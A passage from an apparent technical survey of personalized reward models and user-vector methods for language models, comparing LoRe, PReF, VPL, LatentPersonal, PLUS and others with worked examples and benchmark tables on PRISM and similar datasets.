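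Suppose $K = 2$, with one shared reward for thorough replies and one for brief replies. LoRe requires nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so the only unknown is $a$, the weight on thoroughness. Chloe chooses one reply from each of three pairs. The table shows how much higher or lower her chosen reply scored than the rejected one.

| Chloe's request | Her choice | Thoroughness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
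| Reset a password | Short reply | −2 | +3 |
| Check a rental contract | Long reply | +3 | −1 |
| Convert cups to grams | Short reply | −1 | +2 |

For the password, her chosen reply leads by $-2a + 3(1-a)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns this lead into a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of her three choices shows how well each value of $a$ explains them:

| $a$ | Password | Contract | Cups | All three |
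|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

The best value of $a$ is about 0.31. The simplest way to use it is *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes several replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose a long reply scores 2 on thoroughness and 0.5 on brevity, and a short one scores 0.5 and 1.5. With $a$ rounded to 0.3, the long reply gets 0.95 and the short one 1.2, so Chloe receives the short one, whereas equal weights would have given her the long one.

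However, three answers are little evidence. If Chloe had chosen the long reply about cups and grams, the best value of $a$ would have been about 0.6, and she would have received the long reply.

The weights can also steer a model as it produces its output. In *PIPE*, Ryu, Hsu and colleagues describe each person as a mixture of $K$ base user types and feed this description into an image generator. The resulting images won 66.2% of comparisons with those of the unmodified generator.

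### Earlier methods with user embeddings

Reward models with user embeddings came before those that give each user a few weights on shared rewards. Variational preference learning (VPL), a 2024 method by Poddar and colleagues, infers a vector for each user. P-RLHF, by Li and colleagues, learns an embedding for each training user and places it before the prompt. It trains the language model directly on the comparisons, so the reward is only implicit. For a new user, it uses a generic embedding along with any text that describes them.

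Factored reward models have since outperformed VPL. In a test by Shenfeld and colleagues with simulated users, VPL's replies beat unpersonalized ones 78% of the time after five answers from a user and 80% after 20. The win rate of PReF, a factored model, rose from 77% to 85%. VPL apparently makes little use of additional answers, and it often predicts real people's choices no better than a single shared reward model does.

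Newer alternatives to factored models include *P-GenRM* (2026), which uses a generative reward model. This model can score replies on criteria as specific as openness or nuance, rather than on a fixed list.

### LoRe and the PRISM dataset

The most demanding common test is PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 live conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. The participants rated the replies and also described themselves and what they wanted from an assistant.

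PRISM covers many people but has little data on each. Bose and colleagues dropped everyone with fewer than six dialogues and split the rest into 643 training and 643 held-out users. After they set aside half of each person's dialogues for testing, fewer than four examples per user remained. *EXACT* (2026) counts about 19.5 comparisons per user, presumably because one dialogue can contain several. Even with that many comparisons, separate reward models for ten PRISM users predicted only 50% to 59% of choices, depending on the underlying language model.

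LoRe starts from a pretrained reward model that describes each reply with 4,096 numbers. It leaves this model unchanged and learns a matrix that turns the 4,096 numbers into a few shared rewards. Bose and colleagues tested it on three datasets:

- **PersonalLLM** has simulated users, each a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models. There were 1,000 training users with 45 examples each and 1,000 held-out users with nine.
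- **Reddit TLDR** has real annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts. There were 20 training users with 100 or 150 examples each and 20 held-out users with 50.
- **PRISM** had the 643 training users and 643 held-out users described above.

LoRe predicted 93.3% of held-out users' choices in the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, compared with 86.4% for a single shared reward. On PRISM, it predicted 71.0% of choices, compared with 61.0% for the shared reward and 58.2% for VPL.

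Later tests did not reproduce the PRISM result. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) both reran LoRe as a baseline for their own methods. The table gives the percentage of held-out users' choices that each method predicted, with 150 examples per training user on Reddit TLDR.

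| Dataset | Experiment | One shared reward | LoRe | The experimenters' newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 61.0 | 71.0 | – |
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 64.2 | 63.1 | 65.2 |
| PRISM | Lee and colleagues | 60.2 | 59.7 | 61.6 |
| Reddit TLDR | Bose and colleagues | 64.3 | 66.7 | – |
| Reddit TLDR | Cai and colleagues | 68.2 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Reddit TLDR | Lee and colleagues | 60.4 | 61.0 | 62.4 |

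On PRISM, LoRe originally led by ten points but trailed by about one point or less in both reruns. Lee and colleagues used a different underlying model, which could explain part of the change, but Cai and colleagues closely followed the original setup. Researchers with a new method have little incentive to tune an old one, so the reruns may understate LoRe's performance somewhat. Still, two independent groups found no advantage, so the original 71% is weak evidence of one. The small gain on Reddit TLDR, where each user gave far more answers, did recur.

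### PReF and a test with 28 people

PReF tries to get more out of each answer by choosing its questions. For a pair of replies whose shared rewards differ by $\Delta\phi$, it calculates

$$\sqrt{\Delta\phi^\top H^{-1}\Delta\phi},\qquad H=\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,\Delta\phi_s\Delta\phi_s^\top+\beta I$$

and asks about the pair with the highest value. The sum covers the user's earlier answers, $p_s$ is the predicted probability that the user prefers the first reply in pair $s$, and $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. $H$ is large in directions that earlier answers have covered, so PReF asks about differences that it still knows little about. With simulated users, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

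PReF needs several people's opinions on the same pair of replies to learn its shared rewards, which PRISM lacks because its participants had separate conversations. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had language models play the participants and generate 50 judgements per prompt. PReF's replies beat unpersonalized ones 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten, compared with 61.9% for system prompts that the participants had written themselves. But a language model also judged these comparisons, so the figures mainly measure how well PReF fits simulated people.

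The test with real people is more informative. Twenty-eight volunteers each compared 30 pairs of replies. PReF learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15 pairs. Each of the other 15 pairs contained GPT-4o's default reply and one adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted reply 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. The paper's summary mentions only ten answers per user, but this result used 15.

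The result is encouraging because PReF had learned its shared rewards entirely from simulated users, yet they were useful for real ones. But it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from adapting to preferences that differ between volunteers. If most volunteers liked shorter replies than GPT-4o usually writes, for example, replies adapted to any one of them would have pleased the others too. A comparison with replies adapted to a different volunteer would have tested this.

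### Better starting points for new users

Cai and colleagues' Meta Reward Modeling learns starting weights for new users. During training, it adjusts the shared starting weights by one step to fit a tenth of a user's comparisons, then tests the result on the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the shared rewards so that this one step would have worked better. Users whose choices it predicted badly get more influence.

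With two shared rewards, the method predicted 65.2% of held-out users' choices on PRISM, one point more than a single reward for everyone. Part of this gain came from using a newer pretrained reward model than the baselines did. With the older model, the method reached 64.9%, a lead of 0.7 points. Using more than two shared rewards did not noticeably improve the results.

Cai and colleagues also report that the worst-predicted tenth of held-out users had an average accuracy of 37.9%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. They attribute such results to users whose preferences are hard to learn, but small samples can produce the same pattern. If every user had the same expected accuracy of 64.9% and ten test comparisons, about half of *EXACT*'s count, chance alone would bring the average down to about 37% for the worst tenth, 44% for the worst fifth and 53% for the worst half. These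 are close to the reported figures of 37.9%, 43.9% and 53.2%. PRISM may well include people with unusual tastes, but these results are not good evidence that it does.

The method of Lee and colleagues, Variational Reward Factorization, keeps track of how uncertain it is about each user. Few or conflicting answers lead to more evenly spread weights. When the shared rewards also disagree about a pair, the method moves its prediction towards 50%:

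$$P=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\mu$ is the weighted average of the differences in the shared rewards, and $v$ is their weighted variance. For Chloe's password question with $a$ = 0.3, the differences are −2 and +3, so $\mu$ is 1.5 and $v$ is 5.25. The prediction falls from 82% to 70%.

This caution made the predicted probabilities more trustworthy. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 2.7 percentage points, down from 8.4 with a single shared reward. Accuracy for held-out users improved much less, from 60.2% to 61.6%.

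### How much the shared features contribute

Barreto and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a factored model needs good shared features. They simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a reply, such as its length or number of adverbs. This gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users, of whom they held out 500. With 32 learned features and ten answers from each held-out user, their model predicted about 70% of choices.

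A second model fitted personal weights to features from an ordinary reward model, whose training had not distinguished between raters. It did no better than an unpersonalized model. This makes sense, because if half of the raters like adverbs and half dislike them, their answers cancel out, and representing adverbs would not help an ordinary reward model predict those answers. But the second model may have failed partly for lack of data, since it had to fit an entire final layer, with far more than 32 weights, to ten answers.

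A few personal weights are useful only if the shared features already capture what users disagree about. Good performance by a factored model on held-out users is therefore partly evidence of a good representation, even though the model is called a personalized reward.

The shared parts may also explain much of the small gain from Meta Reward Modeling. In the PRISM experiments, each user's weights were updated in a single step with a learning rate of 0.001, so they probably stayed close to the common starting point. But Cai and colleagues found that accuracy rose as held-out users supplied more examples, which suggests that some of the gain came from fitting the weights to each user. Scoring each user's choices with someone else's weights would help show how much, as it would for LoRe and PReF.

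### Tastes outside the shared rewards

Suppose Chloe also wants replies that cite their sources. No value of $a$ can represent this preference. The same problem arose with Ana's laptop, but here the model learned its features from data. If replies with sources tend to be longer, the system will infer that she likes thoroughness and give her long replies without sources.

LoRe also requires weights to be non-negative, while PReF allows negative ones. If a user dislikes formal replies, LoRe's weight on a shared reward for formality can be zero but not negative, so another shared reward has to favour informality.

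Learning more shared rewards helps only if the training users' choices depend on a property that the existing rewards don't capture. Each added reward also adds a weight to fit for every new user. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six shared rewards when each user gave 40 answers.

Simulated benchmarks can hide this weakness. Every PersonalLLM user is a mixture of the same ten reward models, so a method that recovers those ten can represent every held-out user exactly. LoRe's 93.3% shows it can find this structure when it exists. Barreto and colleagues ran a harder test, with nine of the ten reward models as training users and the tenth as the new user. Their method matched or beat an unpersonalized model in most cases. However, they had removed the examples on which the ten mostly agreed. All ten also reflect average human preferences, so none is likely to represent a user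 with very unusual preferences.

### What accuracy on recorded choices leaves out

Most of these results measure *offline preference accuracy*, the share of recorded choices that a reward model predicts correctly. Wang and colleagues still relied on it in September 2026, on three benchmarks with constructed or simulated preferences. High accuracy does not guarantee that a personalized assistant will produce good new replies, as it must do in use.

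An experiment with P-RLHF illustrates the gap. Li and colleagues took ten annotators from the Reddit data and relabelled their choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. For those three, the trained model wrote nothing. Li and colleagues count this as correct, because the simulated preference was for brevity alone and an empty summary is the shortest possible. But a real person who always picks the shorter of two summaries would still want a summary. Their recorded choices fit both a reward for brevity alone and a reward for short, useful summaries, so offline accuracy cannot distinguish the two.

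Cai and colleagues warn that personalized rewards may be especially vulnerable to such exploitation, because they depend on a few answers about a narrow range of replies. Their experiments did not test generated text.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark meant to predict the quality of generated replies better than earlier benchmarks. For each of 2,830 questions, a language model wrote one reply that met the asker's personal criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. No reward model chose the reply that met the criteria more than 75.94% of the time in any of the three subject areas. VPL scored between 58% and 67%. Rankings on this benchmark matched the quality of generated replies more closely than rankings on earlier benchmarks.

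These scores are hard to interpret as measures of personalization. By default, the reward models received no information about the user, so they could do better than chance only when personal criteria overlapped with what people generally like. Human raters also found the rejected replies somewhat less helpful in general, scoring them 4.3 to 4.55 out of 5, compared with about 4.9 for the chosen ones. Because the dataset has only one question per user, Ma and colleagues had to modify methods such as VPL that normally learn from several.

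Offline accuracy also depends on how consistent people are. If someone would answer the same question differently next week, no model can predict all their choices, and PRISM provides no estimate of this limit. In the *P-GenRM* experiments, an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 63.3% on a version of PRISM, and one with 70 billion scored 63.4%. The data may therefore limit accuracy more than the size of the model does.

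These datasets record each person's preferences over a limited period, so they cannot show whether weights that suit Chloe now will still suit her in a year, or how many more answers it would take to correct a wrong weight.

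## Benchmarks of user vectors inside language models

A reward model scores replies that a language model has already written. A user vector can instead go into the language model and change what it writes. Researchers can then test the replies directly, although replies are harder to score than choices between two options.

### Vectors at the input

A language model first converts each word or part of a word into a vector. A user vector can go in front of these, as if the prompt began with an extra word. Persona-Plug, a method from 2024, works this way. As *CARD* (2026) describes it, Persona-Plug encodes each item in the user's history as a vector $h_i$ and the current request as a vector $x$. Item $i$ then gets the weight

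$$w_i=\frac{e^{x\cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{x\cdot h_j}}$$

Suppose Chloe asks about a recipe, and $x\cdot h_i$ is 2 for an old message about cooking and 0 for one about a rental contract. Then the cooking message gets 88% of the weight. Persona-Plug adds up the weighted history and converts the result into a vector that the language model can process. All users share the parts that compute this vector. Training adjusts these parts and leaves the language model unchanged.

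*ComMer* (2025) criticizes this design because a vector that depends on the current request can't be computed in advance. It also argues that such a small vector makes a user's documents interfere with one another.

*User-LLM* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses *cross-attention*, which lets the layers of a language model draw on a separate set of vectors while they process text. An encoder converts up to 50 events, such as film ratings, into one vector each. *User-LLM* was up to 78.1 times faster than a model that reads the same history as text, and up to 16.33% better on tasks such as predicting the next film. Because the test item was each user's most recent event, every test user had also supplied training data, so the results don't show how well the method works for new people.

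### Shifts in hidden activations

*Representation editing* changes a language model's internal activations as it writes. *Personalize Your LLM* (Zhang, Adila and colleagues, 2025) has the model generate the data used to choose these changes. The model reads some of a user's history, describes the user and a neutral writer, and answers the same requests in both styles. The system compares the activations for the two sets of answers to find a personalized direction and a neutral one. Each edit doubles the activation's component along the personalized direction and removes its component along the neutral one. If the two directions are the first and second coordinates, an activation of (3, 4) becomes (6, 0).

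On a film-tagging task, the method raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 19.8% to 39.6%. However, directions computed from 100 other people gave 36.3% for users with no history, and pooling more people improved the results. Because a shared direction cannot capture what is particular to one user, most of the gain probably came from learning how people in the dataset generally do the task.

In *PerFit*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) separate the activation changes that users share from those specific to each user. They first measured how much each user's activations changed when the prompt included personal information. Depending on the task, one to four directions explained 80% of the variation in these changes, and 20 to 203 explained 95%. Nearly all users' activations shifted the same way along one direction, while their shifts along the others were spread around zero.

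PerFit changes an activation $x$ to

$$x+R^\top(Wx+b-Rx)$$

The rows of $R$ define a few directions. The edit replaces the activation's coordinates along them, $Rx$, with $Wx+b$ and leaves the rest of $x$ unchanged. PerFit first learns one such edit from all users' data, then adds a second edit for each user.

### Low-rank adapters

A third option is to change the model's weights, most of which are in large matrices. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) keeps a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so the model uses $W_0+BA$. The pair is called an *adapter*. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 16, $A$ has 16 rows and $B$ has 16 columns, so together they have only about 131,000 entries to train.

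The most direct way to personalize is to train adapters on each user's history, but adapters for a whole model can contain millions of parameters. PerFit performed about as well as per-user adapters on six tasks with, on average, 92.3% fewer parameters. It tagged 63.0% of films correctly, compared with 60.0% for the adapters, and was slightly worse at paraphrasing tweets. Without the personal edits, film-tagging accuracy fell to 46.6%, so much of the performance on that task depended on them. But Liu and colleagues tested only the 100 or so users with the longest histories for each task. PerFit also has to train at least about 70,000 parameters for each user.

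*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Profile-to-PEFT, which adapts a model to a new user without any training for that user. The method summarizes the user's history in words, adds two relevant past interactions, and encodes this text as a vector. A *hypernetwork*, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, then turns the vector into an adapter. This takes 0.57 seconds per user, compared with about 20 seconds to train an adapter. On average across several tasks, Profile-to-PEFT did slightly better than trained adapters, but trained adapters predicted product ratings better.

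### Sixteen numbers per user

LatentPersonal, the method by Chen and colleagues in which a user's vector scales a shared adapter, makes the personal part much smaller. The change to a weight matrix is

$$\Delta W_u=B\,\mathrm{diag}(z_u)\,A=\sum_{i=1}^{16}z_{u,i}\,b_i a_i^\top$$

where $b_i$ is a column of $B$ and $a_i^\top$ is a row of $A$. Each product $b_i a_i^\top$ is a fixed change to the weights, and $z_{u,i}$ sets its strength for user $u$. If one of these changes happened to shorten replies, Chloe might have a value of 1.5 for it, while someone who likes long replies might have −0.5. In practice, the learned changes need not have such simple meanings.

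To infer $z_u$, the system runs the unmodified language model on a few of the user's past exchanges and averages its final activations. A small network converts the average into a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each entry of $z_u$. During training, the system draws $z_u$ from this distribution and tests how well the adapted model predicts four other exchanges with the same user, so a vector that only stored details of the first exchanges would help little.

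Training also includes an *information bottleneck*, a penalty on how much $z_u$ reveals about the exchanges it came from:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-\ln\sigma_i^2-1\right)$$

The penalty is zero when every $\mu_i$ is 0 and every $\sigma_i$ is 1, because $z_u$ is then random noise with the same distribution for every user. An informative entry with $\mu_i$ = 2 and $\sigma_i$ = 0.5 adds about 2.3 times $\beta$, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.01. Encoding information about the user therefore helps only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

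LatentPersonal's penalty limits how much information each user vector contains. Removing it lowered the method's score with one example from 5.95 to 4.57 out of 10 on HiCUPID, a benchmark of conversations with simulated users, presumably because the vectors then retained too many details of individual conversations. The penalty doesn't restrict the kind of information, so a vector can still contain a sensitive fact if it helps predict replies.

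### From one example to eight

Chen and colleagues compared LatentPersonal with Persona-Plug, Profile-to-PEFT, putting the user's examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning an adapter on those examples. They tested on HiCUPID, PersonaMem and Persona-Iterative-Responses (PIR), which have simulated users, and PRISM, which has real ones. They held all test users out of training. GPT-4.1 mini graded how well the content of each reply suited the user, on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows the average grades for replies by Llama 3.1 8B with one example and with eight.

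| Method | HiCUPID | PRISM | PersonaMem | PIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 3.85 → 5.52 | 4.11 → 5.84 | 4.87 → 6.39 | 4.19 → 6.51 |
| Fine-tuned adapter | 5.57 → 6.26 | 4.05 → 5.23 | 5.97 → 6.40 | 4.28 → 6.67 |
| Persona-Plug | 5.15 → 5.95 | 4.11 → 5.54 | 5.17 → 5.88 | 3.96 → 6.56 |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 5.64 → 6.17 | 4.15 → 5.68 | 5.74 → 6.37 | 4.08 → 6.63 |
| LatentPersonal | 5.95 → 6.24 | 4.28 → 5.79 | 6.14 → 6.42 | 4.38 → 6.58 |

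With one example, LatentPersonal had the highest grade on all four benchmarks. With eight examples, it led only on PersonaMem, while prompting led on PRISM and fine-tuning led on HiCUPID and PIR.

Most of these leads are small compared with their 95% confidence intervals, which typically extend 0.3 to 0.5 points in each direction. LatentPersonal clearly beats prompting with one example on HiCUPID and PersonaMem. Its smaller leads over the other methods are more credible together than individually, because they recurred on at least three of the benchmarks with a second language model, Qwen2.5 7B.

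With 16 examples, the order on PersonaMem reversed for Llama. Fine-tuning scored 7.66, prompting 7.32 and LatentPersonal 6.64. With Qwen2.5, LatentPersonal scored 7.49, slightly ahead of fine-tuning and prompting, so the Llama result does not establish that 16 numbers are too few to hold the information in 16 examples.

LatentPersonal took 0.022 seconds to infer a user's vector from one example and 0.068 seconds from eight. Profile-to-PEFT needed about 0.054 seconds in both cases, and fine-tuning about 0.37. Persona-Plug took at most 0.0014 seconds, so the overhead of recomputing its vector for each request, which *ComMer* criticizes, hardly matters with such short histories.

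Writing the reply took much longer, at about 0.9 seconds with LatentPersonal, just under 0.5 with Persona-Plug, and 2.1 to 2.2 with examples in the prompt. Prompting was nearly as slow with one example as with eight, so prompt length explains little of the difference. The prompted model probably wrote longer replies.

### What the scores measure

The study also used *ROUGE-1*, which counts shared words, to measure how closely the replies matched reference replies. One common version divides twice the number of shared words by the combined length of the two texts. "Visit the bakery by the river" and "Try the small bakery near the river" share four words and have 13 in total, so they score 8/13, or about 0.62. An equally good suggestion in different words could score close to zero.

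| Method | HiCUPID | PRISM | PersonaMem | PIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 0.171 → 0.193 | 0.293 → 0.301 | 0.251 → 0.276 | 0.303 → 0.308 |
| Fine-tuned adapter | 0.389 → 0.398 | 0.284 → 0.264 | 0.345 → 0.345 | 0.381 → 0.385 |
| Persona-Plug | 0.302 → 0.332 | 0.288 → 0.289 | 0.295 → 0.295 | 0.371 → 0.365 |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 0.402 → 0.398 | 0.290 → 0.293 | 0.340 → 0.356 | 0.389 → 0.388 |
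| LatentPersonal | 0.416 → 0.416 | 0.308 → 0.305 | 0.353 → 0.372 | 0.393 → 0.385 |

On this measure, extra examples barely helped LatentPersonal except on PersonaMem. Prompting scored lowest on all three benchmarks with simulated users, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because LatentPersonal had learned from the training users how a benchmark's replies are usually written, and the prompted model had not.

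On HiCUPID, the original model scored 0.161 without any personalization. An adapter that Chen and colleagues trained on the same data, but without user vectors, scored 0.371, and LatentPersonal scored 0.416. So about four fifths of LatentPersonal's improvement over the original model required no information about the individual.

*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by training the prompted model on the task too. The language models were small enough for a phone, and the data were Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and titles of scholarly articles written by real people. Adapters generated by a hypernetwork had the best or nearly the best average ROUGE-1. In nearly all the tests on reviews and posts, they scored higher than a single shared adapter for more than three quarters of users.

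However, the ranking of the methods depends on the measure. Prompting assigned the highest probability to the text users actually wrote, but it scored worst on ROUGE-1.

The grades from GPT-4.1 mini allow for different wording, but they still depend on the reference, because the grader receives it along with the user's history. The grades also don't show that a real user would prefer the reply.

As with factored reward models, simulated users may make a compact vector look better than it is. A few numbers can describe most of the differences between users generated from a short list of attributes, but real people may differ in many more ways. On HiCUPID, vectors with four entries worked about as well as vectors with 16 or 64.

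### Using somebody else's vector

On HiCUPID, Chen and colleagues gave the model another user's vector, averaging the results over five other users for each person. They also tried the average of the training users' vectors.

| Vector | ROUGE-1, one → eight examples | Grade, one → eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.416 → 0.416 | 5.95 → 6.24 |
| Average of the training users | 0.379 → 0.385 | 5.64 → 5.63 |
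| Another user's | 0.337 → 0.308 | 5.48 → 5.42 |

The drop confirms that the vectors contain user-specific information. Another person's vector also performed worse than the average vector, so a wrong inference about someone can do more harm than no inference. The loss in ROUGE-1 grew with the number of examples, probably because the vector then described the wrong person more precisely.

A similar test of Profile-to-PEFT is harder to interpret. Shuffled profiles reduced its classification accuracy from 58.1% to 53.5%, about the same as a common adapter's 53.6%, but random user profiles reduced it only to 57.0%. If the random profiles described other people doing the same task, most of the advantage over the common adapter did not depend on the right person's profile.

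In *Personality Latents*, Cho and Cheong (2026) ran a wrong-person test with real people's writing. They learned a vector of 128 numbers from each person's posts or essays and converted it into 24 vectors placed before the prompt. The language model then answered questions about everyday situations, and a scorer trained on human writing estimated personality from the answers. The 360 test people came equally from three collections, none of them seen in training.

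In one collection, people had labelled themselves with Myers-Briggs personality types. The researchers measured the chance that the scorer would rank a random person with a trait above a random person without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On interview questions, the researchers' vectors scored 0.782 and a version of Persona-Plug scored 0.632. In a separate test using neutral questions, the vectors scored 0.754 and other people's vectors scored 0.499, as one would expect if only a person's own vector helped.

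The results were weaker in the other two collections, which used a different set of personality traits. In one, describing the person's traits in words worked better on neutral questions, and in the other, Persona-Plug did best on interview questions. The strong Myers-Briggs result may be partly due to the source of the data. People who display their type on a forum may also write about it, which would make it easier to infer.

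### The cost of the shared space

These methods need few examples from a new user because they have already learned from many others. LatentPersonal trained one shared adapter per benchmark, using up to 20 exchanges at a time from each training user. For films alone, Ning and colleagues trained on 13.8 million examples from about 83,000 people. Profile-to-PEFT's hypernetwork took about seven and a half hours to train, and Tan and colleagues calculate that the time it saves would make up for this after about 1,450 users.

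The variety of training users seems to matter more than their number. Performance hardly changed when Tan and colleagues increased the share of training users from 20% to 100%. Drawing training users from 50 clusters of similar profiles instead of 10 raised the classification score for unusual users from about 0.51 to 0.56. This fits the theoretical results on diversity.

Augenstein and colleagues warn that a hypernetwork would underserve an "iconoclastic" user and expect only fine-tuning to help such a person much. The evidence doesn't clearly support this. For the users least similar to the training population, Profile-to-PEFT classified 58.1% of items correctly, compared with 52.8% for individually trained adapters, though the individual adapters again did better on product ratings. But Tan and colleagues identified unusual users by the content of their profiles. Someone who writes about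 an obscure hobby may still want the same kind of reply as everyone else, so the test may have included few people with unusual preferences.

### New topics and changing tastes

A vector that captures a person's preferences should also work on subjects the person has never raised. Tan and colleagues could not test this because each user in their data did only one kind of task. Someone who tagged films, for example, never asked for help with an email. Persona-Plug may work especially poorly on a new subject because it gives the most weight to similar past items, and there may be none.

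In the Myers-Briggs test, vectors learned from forum posts affected answers to unrelated questions, such as how the person would react to a cancelled plan. This is the best evidence for transfer, but it concerns broad personality traits. A preference such as "give me the short version, unless it's a contract" may be harder to transfer.

Users' tastes can also change. The encoder in *User-LLM* reads events in order and predicts the most recent one, so it could in principle follow a gradual change. LatentPersonal, however, weights all past exchanges equally. If Chloe gives eight examples in which she wants short replies and then two in which she wants long ones, the new examples make up only a fifth of the average. She would need a total of eight new examples to reach half.

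Chen and colleagues found that the vectors moved less as more examples arrived. This is useful while a person's tastes stay the same, but it could slow the vector's adjustment when those tastes change. They acknowledge that they have not studied evolving preferences. A system could drop old exchanges and recompute the vector in a fraction of a second, but it would first have to identify which exchanges no longer reflected the person's tastes.

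## Benchmarks of written profiles against vectors

A written profile can go into the prompt of any language model, and the user can read it, whereas a user vector is useful only to a model trained to work with it. Prompting did about as well as LatentPersonal once users supplied eight examples, and researchers have since begun training language models to write better profiles.

### How PLUS trains a profile writer

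Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, introduced a method called PLUS, which combines two language models. A summarizer reads a few of the user's past exchanges and writes a profile $z$ of at most 50 or 100 words, depending on the dataset. A reward model reads this profile along with a new request and scores possible replies. If the user preferred reply A to reply B, both models train to increase

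$$\log\sigma\big(r(A\mid z)-r(B\mid z)\big)$$

This is the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that the user picks A.

Training alternates between the two models. While the reward model stays fixed, the summarizer writes profiles for a batch of users, and the value of the formula for each finished profile is its reward. Reinforcement learning then makes the wording of high-reward profiles more likely. Next, the summarizer stays fixed while the reward model learns to predict the users' choices from the new profiles. Nobody has to write example profiles, because profiles are judged by how well they help predict what the user chooses.

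Suppose Chloe chose the short reply about resetting a password. With the profile "prefers brief, practical answers", the reward model might score that reply 1.5 higher than the long one. The predicted probability that she chose the short reply is then 82%, and the profile's reward is −0.20. The profile "interested in passwords and rental contracts" doesn't help the reward model choose between the replies, so the probability stays at 50% and the reward is −0.69. Because the first profile gets a higher reward, the summarizer learns to write more profiles like it.

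### New users and new topics

Nam and colleagues tested PLUS on two datasets with simulated users. In Pets, half the users want to hear about cats and half about dogs. In UltraFeedback, users differ in whether they value qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and the researchers kept only pairs of replies on which users disagree. The table shows the percentage of users' choices that small reward models predicted correctly. In the new-animals column, the models were trained on cats and dogs, then tested on users who preferred rabbits or birds.

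| Information about the user | Cats and dogs | New animals | UltraFeedback, two qualities | UltraFeedback, four qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one shared reward) | 44.2 | 49.5 | 58.1 | 53.5 |
| Vector (VPL) | 100 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 54.2 |
| Past exchanges in full | 100 | 72.5 | 59.6 | 57.2 |
| Untrained summary | 96.2 | 85.8 | 59.9 | 56.9 |
| PLUS summary | 99.8 | 93.7 | 69.4 | 62.1 |
| The true preference, in words | 100 | 100 | 69.1 | 70.6 |

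Nam and colleagues report relative gains of 11% to 77% over a shared reward. The 77% gain is on Pets, where a shared reward can do no better than chance, so the gains of about 9 to 11 percentage points on UltraFeedback are more informative. For new users and topics, Nam and colleagues report a 25% gain over the best earlier personalized method.

The result for new animals shows a weakness of vectors. VPL learned to separate cat lovers from dog lovers perfectly, but its vector was useless for someone who liked rabbits. Much of PLUS's advantage here comes from using words instead of a vector, since even the untrained summarizer reached 85.8%. The 95% intervals for the trained and untrained summarizers extend about 10 points in each direction, so this test doesn't establish that training the summarizer helped.

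UltraFeedback provides better evidence that training the summarizer helps. When Nam and colleagues replaced the trained summarizer with GPT-4o, a much larger model, accuracy fell by about 10 points with two qualities, but by less than 2 points with four. An untrained summarizer often describes what past conversations were about instead of what the user liked about the replies. For one person in Pets, it wrote that the user prefers short, factual information, and did not mention the animal.

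The comparison with full past exchanges covers only very short histories of two to four exchanges per user. Larger reward models given these exchanges still did worse on UltraFeedback than smaller ones given PLUS summaries. PLUS also worked almost as well when given only the replies users had chosen, whereas VPL requires comparisons between chosen and rejected replies.

### Real users and the 72% win rate

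On PRISM, which has real users, the advantage nearly disappeared. For people whose other conversations were in the training data, PLUS predicted 62.9% of choices, compared with 60.4% for VPL and 59.8% for a shared reward. For 308 new users, PLUS fell to 59.7%, while the shared reward reached 62.9% and untrained summaries reached 62.3%. Nam and colleagues attribute this to too little data for such varied people. PLUS may have learned to write about differences that mattered among the training users but not among the new ones.

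They also gave the summaries to GPT-4o, without training it further. Replies written with a summary won 72% of comparisons with GPT-4o's default replies, and the figure was 69% in a similar test with GPT-4.1. All the users were new, so the results suggest that a profile can be moved to a proprietary model that offers no access to its internals.

However, the judge was another reward model, given each person's survey answers about what they value in an assistant. It predicted only 62.3% of new users' actual choices, slightly fewer than the shared reward did. The test also didn't compare the results with those from another person's summary. Many PLUS summaries describe a preference for detailed, balanced answers, which the judge might score highly for almost anyone.

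In a second test, which used people's real choices, GPT-4o had to predict which of two replies a new user had preferred. The summary raised its accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1%. GPT-4.1 scored 74.35% with or without the summary. One explanation is that the summaries mostly helped GPT-4o predict what people in general like, which GPT-4.1 could already do.

### BLUE: training text with a reward from vectors

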